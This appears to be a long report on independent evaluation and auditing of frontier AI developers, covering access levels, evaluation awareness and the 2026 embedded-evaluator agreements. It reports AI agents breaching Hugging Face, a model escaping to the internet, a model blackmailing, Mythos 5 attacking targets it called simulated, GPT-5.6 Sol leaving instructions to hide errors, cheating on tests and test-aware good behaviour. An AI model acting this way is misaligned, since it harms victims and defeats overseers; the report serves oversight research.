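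This may be because the developers were usually right, which is plausible for models like Opus 4 that couldn't work reliably for more than an hour, or because the evaluators lacked the access or time to prove them wrong. The public record isn't enough to tell which, partly because evaluators choose what to examine and developers often have a say in what evaluators publish.

An evaluator's confirmation is still useful if the evaluator would have reported any disagreement. METR's criticism in May 2026 shows that it is willing to disagree, which makes its agreement in October 2025 more credible.

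Of the two incidents in July 2026, one came to light when a victim noticed an attack, and the other when AISI found behaviour it wasn't looking for. Neither began with an evaluator testing a developer's claim, yet people learned more from each about how frontier agents behave than they had from most planned assessments. That is a reason for evaluators to investigate incidents as well as review documents, and METR has called for independent investigations of the most serious ones.

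### From the test to real use

Independent evaluators have one less motive to misread a test, but the test itself can still be flawed. In 2025 AISI researchers criticised much of the work on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its operators don't share. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that they faulted many tests for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. They compared the field to 1970s research that took stories about chimpanzees using sign language too seriously. In one widely reported experiment, a Claude model blackmailed a fictional employee, but the experimenters had kept closing off its other options until it did.

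Tests like that show what a model can do under pressure, but they don't measure how often it will do it. AISI calls tests for misalignment "still nascent" and says they are much harder to design than tests of ability, because they have to establish whether a model will misbehave when it gets the chance. The replays of the Mythos 5 incident are an improvement because the researchers changed one fact at a time and compared several models from the same starting point, the kinds of control that AISI's researchers had found missing. But AISI acknowledges that its analysis covers only hacking tests and that the same faults may not appear elsewhere.

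Tests of ability have a related problem. According to AISI, standard tests limit how much computing power an agent may use, and raising the limit changes both the ability they measure and how fast the best models seem to improve. METR made a similar objection to Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 made clear errors on tasks longer than tens of minutes. METR thought the model might reliably complete hour-long programming tasks with a very elaborate and expensive set-up, such as one that compared a thousand attempts. A score therefore depends on the budget as well as the model, and a well-funded attacker may have a larger budget than the evaluator.

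Cheating can inflate scores. AISI found cheating in all its tests of hacking ability. An agent that finds the answer without breaking in gets credit for a skill it may not have, unless someone reads the record of what it did.

Evaluators also test their own methods, and these trials can be too easy. Anthropic asked four teams to find a hidden flaw that other researchers had deliberately trained into a model, and three succeeded. METR thought this showed little, because the planted behaviour was broad, common and easy to trigger. The trials left it unclear whether Anthropic would catch rarer or subtler behaviour.

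### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness weakens any result that depends on good behaviour. Suppose a model behaves well in all 1,000 of an evaluator's scenarios. If the scenarios are a fair sample of real use, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the model misbehaves less than about 0.3% of the time. But if the model recognised 900 of them as tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 100 count, and the limit rises to about 3%. If it did so in all 1,000, the evaluator has learned nothing about how it behaves outside tests. The evaluator usually doesn't know how many scenarios the model recognised.

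AISI tested whether models would undermine safety research, but says it can't rule out that they behaved differently because they knew they were being tested. Reading the chain of thought helps when a model writes down its suspicion. However, METR argues in its 2025 review that training could teach a model to recognise tests without any written reasoning, just as a person can sense that a situation is staged before they can say why. METR considered this a significant weakness in Anthropic's argument but still accepted the conclusion. Its main reasons were experience with earlier models and Opus 4's very limited abilities, though the second reason weakens with each generation of models.

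Disguising a test is difficult. In April 2026 AISI described putting an open-source agent in a sealed environment and trying to keep it from learning where it was. The agent identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators, and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research.

People usually worry that a model will behave better in a test than in real use. The Mythos 5 incident raises the opposite possibility, that a model does something terrible because it concludes that nothing around it is real. Telling Mythos 5 that its targets were real didn't reduce its attacks, which counts against the perhaps less alarming explanation that it was simply mistaken. It tended to conclude wrongly that its targets were simulated, and The Indian Express reports that it never made the opposite mistake. An unbiased reasoner would err in both directions. AISI calls this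 "motivated reasoning", which suggests that the belief in a simulation was at least partly an excuse.

AISI adds that a chain of thought alone can't show what drove a model's actions, and that finding out would take more information about the model's training. An outside evaluator can usually get that information only from the developer.

### Small teams and very long records

The Hugging Face investigation shows how little of the evidence a few people can read. The investigators had six days and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). Even at two million tokens each, one person reading full time would need about 65 years to read them all.

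They therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that a careful person would have avoided. One overlooked a large amount of missing data in a chart. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues caught these errors but expect that others remain.

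METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which would pay for many investigations of this size. But it also needs people who can judge whether an AI system's summary of a long and confusing record is right, and it has to protect what companies show it. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. METR believes that nobody reached sensitive information.

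Another problem at OpenAI was that the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis, and copies of that model made up about 5% of the agents they were investigating. They found that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive, and a second copy, asked to look again, suggested that the first had been too harsh. The investigators saw no sign that the model was lying to them but weren't confident they would have noticed. A model from a different developer would at least be less likely to have the same blind spots, but OpenAI would have to let a competitor's system read its unredacted records.

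## How much must an outsider see before the developer's word is no longer needed?

The investigators of the Hugging Face breach could use a random sample to check that they had nearly all the relevant transcripts, but they had no similar way to check most of what OpenAI told them. What an evaluator can verify depends on what the developer lets it see inside the model and the company.

### Kinds of access

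*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers, much as a customer does. The evaluator can count how many hacking puzzles the model solves and look for prompts that get past its filter, but often can't explain a low score. The model could lack the skill, the filter could have blocked the answer, or the model could have recognised the test and deliberately underperformed.

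Grey-box access gives the evaluator partial access to the model's internals. The evaluator might read the raw chain of thought, see the probabilities the model gave to each possible next word, or train the model further on the evaluator's own examples. Further training is useful for checking elicitation. If a week of training on similar puzzles raises a model's score from 19 to 45, the developer's score of 19 was a poor guide to what an attacker could get the model to do.

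An evaluator who can edit a model's chain of thought can also check whether the model behaves well because it suspects it is being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed this suspicion from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3, and the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted it instead, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator who could only send prompts would have measured a rate of about 13% and could not have learned that removing the suspicion nearly doubled it.

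With white-box access, the evaluator sees everything, including the weights, the training data, the design documents and the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Activations can reveal a suspicion of being tested that the model never writes down. Claude Mythos Preview wrote that it might be in a test 0.8% of the time, but when Anthropic examined its activations, they indicated this suspicion 6.5% of the time. Methods for reading activations are new, so 6.5% may be far from the true rate, but an outsider without this access can't estimate the rate at all.

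Apollo Research therefore asks that outside evaluators get access equivalent to what the developer's own testers had, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it. Apollo does this kind of testing for a living and would benefit from the rule, but it is hard to see how an outside team could confirm an internal result with weaker tools than the developer's testers had.

An evaluator with complete access to the weights still couldn't tell whether the developer raised its pass mark from 25 to 35 after seeing a score of 31. To find out, the evaluator needs dated records and people to question. Brundage and colleagues list meeting notes, decision logs, incident reports, records of how the company used its computing power, and interviews with staff. An evaluator with black-box access to the model and full access to these records might be able to check more of a safety case than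 one who had only the weights.

### The four assurance levels

The assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 combine access to the model with access to the company.

A level 1 audit, which gives limited assurance, usually takes a few weeks and covers one system. The auditors query several versions of the model, read its chain of thought and can switch off its filters. The company gives them an overview of its safeguards, an organisation chart and written statements about how it trained the model. The auditors also run their own private tests, make a limited attempt to break the safeguards and interview key staff. They should find dangerous abilities that standard methods bring out, but could easily miss ones that take sophisticated elicitation. Brundage and colleagues considered this level already achievable, and counted METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage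 report among the first examples.

Level 2, moderate assurance, takes months. The auditors get grey-box access to the company's key systems, samples of its training and testing logs, its unredacted safety cases and its records of past decisions. They rerun a sample of the company's tests to see whether they get the same results, look for signs of sandbagging inside the model, and interview people in the safety, security, policy and product teams. Brundage and colleagues expected this to be possible by early to mid-2026 if companies and auditors worked out how to protect secrets and agreed on methods. In November, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said outside assessors would get model checkpoints, source code and training data where an evaluation needs them, which is much of the technical access level 2 requires.

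Level 3, high assurance, lasts for years. The auditors have white-box access to every model and can examine any system, process or decision. They review training runs and releases as they happen and read internal messages about safety. Several accredited auditors take part, someone other than the company pays them, and an oversight body can inspect their work. Brundage and colleagues thought Level 3 might be ready by early 2027 if serious investment began soon.

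Level 4, very high assurance, is continuous and borrows methods from arms control. Tamper-evident logs cover all the company's computing, separate teams make unannounced visits, and specialists take sample chips apart to look for tampering. A country might want this before relying on a rival's promise to restrict its AI development. Brundage and colleagues called level 4 infeasible when they wrote, but gave late 2027 as a possible date on the same condition.

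The important boundary is between levels 2 and 3. At levels 1 and 2, auditors can catch errors, including careless ones, but they assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. At levels 3 and 4, they try to rule out deception.

Suppose a developer has switched off its hacking filter for 1% of its business accounts, and nobody remembers doing so. Auditors who check 300 accounts at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one. But suppose an employee knows about these accounts and leaves them off the list that the auditors sample from. The auditors could then check every account on the list and find nothing wrong. To catch this, they need a second source that the employee doesn't control, such as billing records or a log of everything the servers processed. Level 3 costs so much more than level 2 largely because auditors need such a source for nearly everything the developer tells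 them.

### What each level leaves on trust

In the worked example, a reader of the safety case for the imaginary hacking model had to take five things on trust. The table applies Brundage and colleagues' descriptions to each.

| Point taken on trust | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tested model is the one released | Remains | Removed, unless the company is deceiving the auditors | Removed while the monitoring works | Removed, short of an unknown method of evasion |
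| Elicitation was strong enough | Remains | Reduced | Reduced further | Remains in part |
| The developer reported all the results | Remains | Reduced, because auditors can spot selective reporting in the areas they sample | Mostly removed | Removed, short of an unknown method of evasion |
| The tested safeguards run in the live service | Remains | Reduced | Removed while the monitoring works | Removed, short of an unknown method of evasion |
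| The pass mark came before the results | Remains | Removed, unless someone forged the records | Removed, because auditors watch the decision | Removed |

A dated copy of the pass mark would clear the last row at any level. No level completely clears the row on elicitation, because nobody can prove that a better elicitation method doesn't exist. At level 4 the reader hardly relies on the developer's honesty, but still relies on the developer and the auditors together being good enough at testing. More access to company records won't change that.

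The third row is harder to clear than it looks, because running an extra set of 100 puzzles takes hardly any computing power and leaves a much smaller trace than a hidden training run. Even at level 3, the auditors' best chance of finding a hidden test may be a stray message or an employee who mentions it.

### Right about the model and wrong about the company

An audit's conclusion can be correct about what the auditors examined and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four kinds, any of which could occur in an audit of the imaginary developer.

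*Portfolio blindness* means judging a company by its most visible system. The auditors confirm that people using the filtered public model solve only 9 of the 100 exploitation puzzles, but the company's engineers work with a stronger, unfiltered research model that has permission to change internal code. This has already been a problem in practice, because most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of a model that no customer could use.

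*Configuration drift* makes an audit's conclusion go out of date even when the model file hasn't changed. If a company's system is audited in February, and the company then connects the model to a new tool in March and loosens the filter in April after complaints, the audit report no longer describes the system in use.

The paper uses the term *non-compositional safety and security* for cases where parts that are safe separately become dangerous together. For example, a model might pass a safety test because it refuses to write a complete attack. A user could then write a program that splits the attack into twenty innocent-looking requests, sends each in a separate conversation and joins the answers. Testing a model by itself can also overstate the risk, since a model that looks dangerous alone may pose little risk inside strong controls.

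*Boundary mismatch* occurs when a review checks a well-protected route to the model and overlooks a less protected one. The public service has passwords, usage limits and monitoring, but the weights are on a poorly protected internal server. A thief who copies them can run the model without the filter, and non-experts using the unfiltered model score 31. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen.

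They propose auditing the company as a whole and checking each part about as often as it changes. An annual or half-yearly review might be enough for governance, a new training run or a serious incident would trigger its own review, and software would monitor the live service continuously. An audit's conclusions would lapse automatically when an assumption behind them stopped holding. This is a lot to ask of evaluators as small as today's. Until it is possible, auditors can at least list the company's other models and systems in their report and state that nobody examined them.

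### Testing before the final checkpoint

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst dangers may arise while only the company is using the model. Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) calls this stage internal deployment.

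Two of OpenAI's disclosures in July 2026 support the argument. One was the Hugging Face breach, and the other concerned an unreleased model. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that this model ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted the results publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compares this sort of failure to a new aircraft that crashes on bystanders during a test flight.

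A model in internal use can also affect its successors. Anthropic said in June that Claude writes more than 80% of its internal code. Transformer points out that a model with bad intentions could subtly fudge experimental results or steer researchers towards false leads. By the time outsiders tested the next model, it might already have been trained with code that the earlier model had sabotaged.

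Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its developer's control:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it during internal deployment.
4. Someone would notice if the model reasoned about it.

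Testing the final checkpoint provides evidence mainly about the second claim. To check the others, an evaluator needs access to the training data and rewards, the records of internal use, and the monitoring system.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) explains why an earlier checkpoint might reveal scheming that the final one hides. A schemer escapes detection only if it chooses well when to misbehave and researchers can't follow its reasoning. A model might acquire bad goals before it learns to conceal them. If so, tests could expose scheming in a checkpoint from the third week of training even if one from the tenth week passes every test.

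The least intrusive way for outsiders to look for this is to send the developer a fixed set of tests to run on each checkpoint. Querying the checkpoints directly is more useful, because outsiders can follow up on odd answers. With deeper access, they could inspect the training data to see whether the model behaved badly in training and was rewarded for it.

Outsiders could also review the developer's decisions during training. Suppose staff notice alarming passages in the model's chain of thought and train it on nicer-looking examples, then do the same a month later when more alarming passages appear. Each response is sensible, but after enough rounds staff may have taught the model to write acceptable reasoning without changing what it is inclined to do. A log of what staff saw and how they responded would let an outsider count the rounds. Apollo thinks reviewing such a log would expose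 fewer trade secrets than inspecting the data, but admits that nobody knows how many rounds are too many.

The proposal assumes that scheming is easier to detect during training, and Apollo Research says it is "very uncertain" about this. Nobody has yet seen a model start scheming in an ordinary training run, so nobody knows how to test for it properly. But the checks can run alongside training, so they need not delay a release.

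Outsiders who are present earlier may still miss a problem. OpenAI's own staff were present before the Hugging Face attack and had some warning, but the attack still happened. The final checkpoint, with its filters, is still the right thing to test for misuse by the public, because that is what the public will get. AISI would test throughout a model's life: when it overtakes the previous best model, when the company adds new tools or features, and when outsiders discover better ways to draw out its capabilities.

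### The case for limiting access

The right amount of access depends on what outside assessment is for. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes it as a complement to a company's internal safety work, not a replacement. The Forum considers it particularly valuable when a model is near a dangerous threshold, when a safeguard is new, or when a test needs classified knowledge. Hurel and colleagues summarise the Forum's view as being that assessors should confirm that the developer's tests were sound, apply independent methods, and add expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

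None of these tasks includes checking whether the developer is lying. If the Forum is right about the purpose, levels 1 and 2 are enough, and many developers would find anything more intrusive hard to accept. People who want to stop relying on the developer's honesty need at least level 3. Some arguments about access therefore come from disagreement about how much to distrust the developer.

Companies also have good reasons to keep some material from outsiders, whatever the outsiders' purpose. Hurel and colleagues held workshops with evaluators, developers and security specialists, and rated how much each type of access increases risks such as theft and tampering. They rated permission to change a model's internals as the most dangerous, because an intruder who obtained it could plant a hidden flaw that affects every later user. Even black-box access carries some risk, because a competitor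 who sends enough queries can use the answers to train a cheaper copy of the model, a technique called distillation. Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Google supported the project, so the ratings may give somewhat more weight to developers' worries than an evaluator would.

The closest precedent for a leak through outside access is from February 2023, when Meta sent the LLaMA model files to approved outside researchers. The complete model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. An audit doesn't require a company to send out its weights, because evaluators can work on the company's machines. OpenAI took this approach in a pilot review in the summer of 2026. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators used OpenAI's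 devices, which never left the premises.

Apollo Research distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk from secrets that fit in a sentence. If the weights take up 2,000 gigabytes and the network lets evaluators send out at most one gigabyte a day, copying the model would take them five and a half years. A transfer limit doesn't protect a training method that someone can explain in thirty words, because an evaluator who has understood it can remember it. For secrets like that, companies have to rely on confidentiality agreements, and on giving evaluators an older training run or a narrow slice of the data.

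Some details are dangerous to share. The answer key to a bioweapons test may contain information that the test is meant to help keep out of people's hands, and a list of known weaknesses in a filter would help anyone trying to get past it. The law also limits access. Brundage and colleagues mention privacy rules on datasets and export controls that may bar foreign nationals from seeing certain information. But these are better reasons to choose carefully who sees such material and where than to keep it from everyone outside the company. A government laboratory with cleared staff may be a safer place for the answer key than the developer's own servers.

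There is little evidence that evaluators leak secrets. Hurel and colleagues cite a Google employee charged with stealing AI secrets for Chinese companies, but he was an insider, and they say their examples don't necessarily come from outside evaluations. However, evaluators have had few opportunities to leak secrets so far, and deeper access would make them more attractive targets for spies. Many sensible precautions are ordinary, such as screening staff, giving each person access only to what they need, and making passwords expire when the work ends.

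### Checking more while seeing less

Several techniques would let evaluators verify a claim without seeing all the information behind it. Brundage and colleagues assessed how developed most of them were as of January 2026.

| Technique | What it could establish | Readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model fingerprinting | That the live model is the one the auditors tested | Emerging, with limits that researchers didn't yet understand well |
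| Compute accounting | That the company has no large training run it hasn't disclosed | Difficult to do well, so auditors at the lower levels take the figures on trust |
| Proof of training | That a particular model came from the declared training process | A research priority for levels 3 and 4 |
| Sealed evaluation | A test result, with the model and the test hidden from the other side | Tried on small models, and too inefficient for frontier ones |
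| Zero-knowledge proofs | That a hidden model meets a stated condition | Under development, and too demanding to use at scale |

A digital fingerprint of the approved model file doesn't prove that customers are using that file, because the company could keep it in storage and run a different one. So auditors also want to identify the live model from its behaviour, for instance by sending the approved and live models the same thousand prompts and comparing the statistics of their answers. This may reveal a change to the weights. There has been little research on whether it would reliably reveal a change to the filter, which the safety case for the hacking model depends on, or to the model's standing instructions.

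In **compute accounting**, auditors track computing power the way financial auditors track money. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, which provide 216 million chip-hours over 90 days, and its records account for 97% of them, leaving about 6.5 million unexplained. If a frontier training run takes 50 million chip-hours, the auditors can rule out a secret one. But if retraining the existing model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes only 5,000, the unexplained chip-hours are enough to do it more than a thousand times. The auditors must also be sure the company used only those 100,000 chips, since it could have rented more elsewhere.

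**Proof of training** would link a model to the record of how it was trained. The developer would keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. An auditor could then, for example, rerun a few randomly chosen stretches of training and check that each leads from one saved checkpoint to the next. If this worked for frontier models, a developer would find it much harder to present one model's clean training history as another's.

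A **zero-knowledge proof** is a mathematical certificate that a statement about hidden data is true. It goes a step beyond sealed evaluation because a developer could use it to prove to anyone that its secret model met an agreed condition, without anyone having to trust an auditor. Someone would still have to choose the condition, and safety is much harder to specify than a test result such as "solves fewer than 25 of these 100 puzzles".

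All of these methods are weakest against small actions with large consequences. Brundage and colleagues cite disabling a safety feature and carrying the weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, neither of which shows up in a record of computing power used. Here they suggest methods that need no new technology, including protected channels for whistleblowers and rewards for employees who report what the company has hidden. They also suggest placing auditors inside the company with about the same access as its staff, as American regulators already do at the largest banks and nuclear power plants.

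## What do the 2026 agreements with embedded evaluators allow?

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei's essay on slowing AI development, which asks every frontier developer to give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished model. Amodei committed Anthropic to this without waiting for its rivals. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed on 12 September and also pledged "employee-like access", according to *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026).

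Later that month, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (which NPR calls SpaceXAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. These pledges are voluntary. They are also much weaker than what Amodei and Altman had promised, since a company could arguably keep its word by paying one firm to read its safety policies for a week.

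The embedding agreements of October and November cover only Anthropic and OpenAI. NPR's report on the Accord named only those two companies as already expanding their work with outside evaluators. Google and Meta had let METR examine their internal models for its joint report in the spring, but that was a single exercise that ended months before the Accord.

The two companies and the evaluators had trouble agreeing on what the evaluators could publish. Amodei had said evaluators should report key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". Yet on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. By 8 October, one of the two people said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. Anthropic replied that the description didn't fit all its discussions, and that evaluators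 it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Reuters reports that six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

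METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions within narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. METR told Reuters that its report would openly describe the limits of its access (*Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*).

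Reuters reports that METR can't see Anthropic's customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture, but UA.News says Anthropic can remove these from a report. The discrepancy could matter for architecture. Suppose a new design let a model do more of its reasoning in internal numbers and less in words, so that monitors reading its chain of thought missed more. An evaluator who didn't know this would keep trusting the monitors, whereas one who knew would trust them less even if they couldn't publish the reason.

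The agreements protect the evaluators' conclusions more than their evidence. The headline of *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) says the company won't be able to silence the evaluators, which is right about their conclusions. But METR's study of Anthropic's research speed shows how much a reader can lose when a conclusion is published without most of the evidence for it.

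METR is in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is currently in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review. Starting cautiously with an unfamiliar partner is reasonable, but it also gives an evaluator that hopes to reach a higher tier a reason to keep its first review mild.

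Arrangements with two other possible evaluators are at an earlier stage. Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, is to test models and check whether they behave as intended. Anthropic is in early discussions with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents broke into.

Anthropic compares the METR arrangement with the American practice of stationing government examiners permanently in the largest banks. Both involve daily presence and access to internal records, but bank examiners have more power, because they work for an agency that can order the bank to change and the bank can't remove them. SE Gyges objected in September that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The October terms gave METR firmer publication rights than many people had expected, but they didn't resolve that objection.

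### Four evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November and gave each a different job. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for subversion. They will check the four claims from Apollo's earlier proposal, which concern training, testing, internal use and detection. They have some reason to look, since UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI had found that GPT-5.6 Sol, while still in training, began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors from users.

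For the first stage, OpenAI promised Apollo access to selected models and checkpoints, including unreleased ones, training data, records of how staff intervened in training, and behaviour that its monitors had flagged. OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not just because it makes the company look bad. Apollo plans two public reports. In the terms that thezvi quotes, OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge.

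The rules on talking to staff are stricter. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can discuss confidential matters with, although Apollo can suggest names. Both sides must keep a record of formal conversations, and the evaluators work on OpenAI's machines, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts the evaluators, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. An employee worried about a training run can therefore hardly tell Apollo in confidence. Even if the employee does speak, Apollo can publish the information only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it some other way.

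METR has much narrower access to OpenAI than to Anthropic. Its first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, the phase of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can sample its checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. The two organisations have provisionally agreed on a second task, another test of OpenAI's monitors.

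Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi says this looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair. Goodfire could make OpenAI's models safer without giving outsiders much more reason to believe they are.

The fourth evaluator, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, sets out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, its staff will examine how well OpenAI's internal tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model games the scoring instead of doing the task. They get a handful of models with their raw chains of thought, a selection of OpenAI's tests, many transcripts and some safety case documents. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides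 whether to provide it, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what it received. Transluce says this access is "not comparable" to employee-level access.

Transluce controls the text of its report, but it can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. That is a large gap, because most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of such a model. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests worked on the released models but failed on an internal one, the public would learn only about the success. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people other than OpenAI's managers would know about the failure. It can also take disputes about access and redaction to the committee.

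The table compares three of the agreements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, checkpoints and training records | A handful of models, with selected tests and transcripts |
| Choice of questions | METR's own, on risks, incidents and practices | Four claims, with a scope agreed with OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
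| Staff interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Employees OpenAI has approved, with formal talks on record | None among the listed terms |
| Right to publish | Yes, with no veto | Yes, in two reports | Yes, except about internal-only models |
| Redaction | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute publicly | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
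| Duration and exit | Voluntary, and meant to be ongoing | Voluntary, for four months | Voluntary, for six weeks, with a fuller follow-up intended in early 2027 |

The wording of the redaction rules matters because nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is "non-public information". Suppose an evaluator plants 40 attempts at sabotage and OpenAI's monitor misses 12. OpenAI could ask the evaluator to remove both numbers and the description of the monitor, leaving only the statement that the monitor missed some attempts, which would be just as true if it had missed one. The evaluator could add that the redactions weakened the report, but readers still wouldn't know whether the result was alarming.

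### Measured against published principles

Before these agreements, several of the parties had published principles for embedded evaluation. In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the developer makes specific safety claims, and evaluators try to verify or refute them and report the results publicly. Apollo warned that embedding "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. In a proposal published the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about access limits and redactions. Under OpenAI's principles, from September, a developer and its assessors should agree on scope and access before testing begins, they should disclose methods and conflicts of interest, and assessors should control their findings.

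The agreements' greatest strength is that METR, Apollo and Transluce can all tell the public what they couldn't check. This matters because a reader who knows that an evaluator never saw the internal models won't take a report that found no problems as proof that the company has none. Transluce will also document its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which should make assessments easier to compare.

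Anthropic comes much closer than OpenAI to METR's proposal for private interviews. OpenAI's terms for Apollo are nearly the opposite of that proposal, since OpenAI approves the interviewed employees in advance and has a record of what they said.

Neither company appears to have agreed to delay anything because of an evaluator's findings. An evaluator could report in April that a company's monitors were inadequate for a model the company had released in February. The report might still change the company's next decision through embarrassment or persuasion, but that is much less weight in decisions than Apollo asked for.

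In late September, Apollo Research argued that meaningful external testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. Less than two months later it agreed to work with selected models and approved staff, even though, according to EconoTimes, it had said the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. There is still a decent case for accepting, because Apollo gets to see things no outsider has seen, it can say what is missing, and a successful pilot may lead to more access. But OpenAI benefits from Apollo's reputation as soon as it announces the agreement, while the public has to wait for the reports to learn how much Apollo could check.

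### How far this is from an employee's access

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that OpenAI's evaluators have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. She asked people to imagine being an "employee" who had no Slack and could discuss company information only with approved coworkers.

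The lack of access to Slack messages may be the most serious of these limits. Employees in an interview answer the questions they are asked, and by then they usually know which answers would cause trouble. Messages from the week of a decision show what people thought before anyone asked. If an engineer wrote "this monitor is basically off for long runs," an evaluator with Slack access would find the message in minutes by searching for the monitor's name. Without access, the evaluator would have to think to ask that engineer whether the monitor works on long runs.

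Opening the messages to evaluators exposes personal matters, customers' information and trade secrets, and staff who know that outsiders are reading may voice their doubts in person instead. A company could reduce these problems by letting evaluators search only the channels about training and safety, where many messages would be too routine for anyone to mind.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, and that there is a process for getting OpenAI to confirm what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" its researchers use. That may well be true of the technical material. But the lack of standards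 doesn't explain why OpenAI chose terms so far below "employee-like", Altman's phrase, or why its announcement didn't mention his pledge. As thezvi points out, OpenAI cited the weaker promise in the White House Accord instead.

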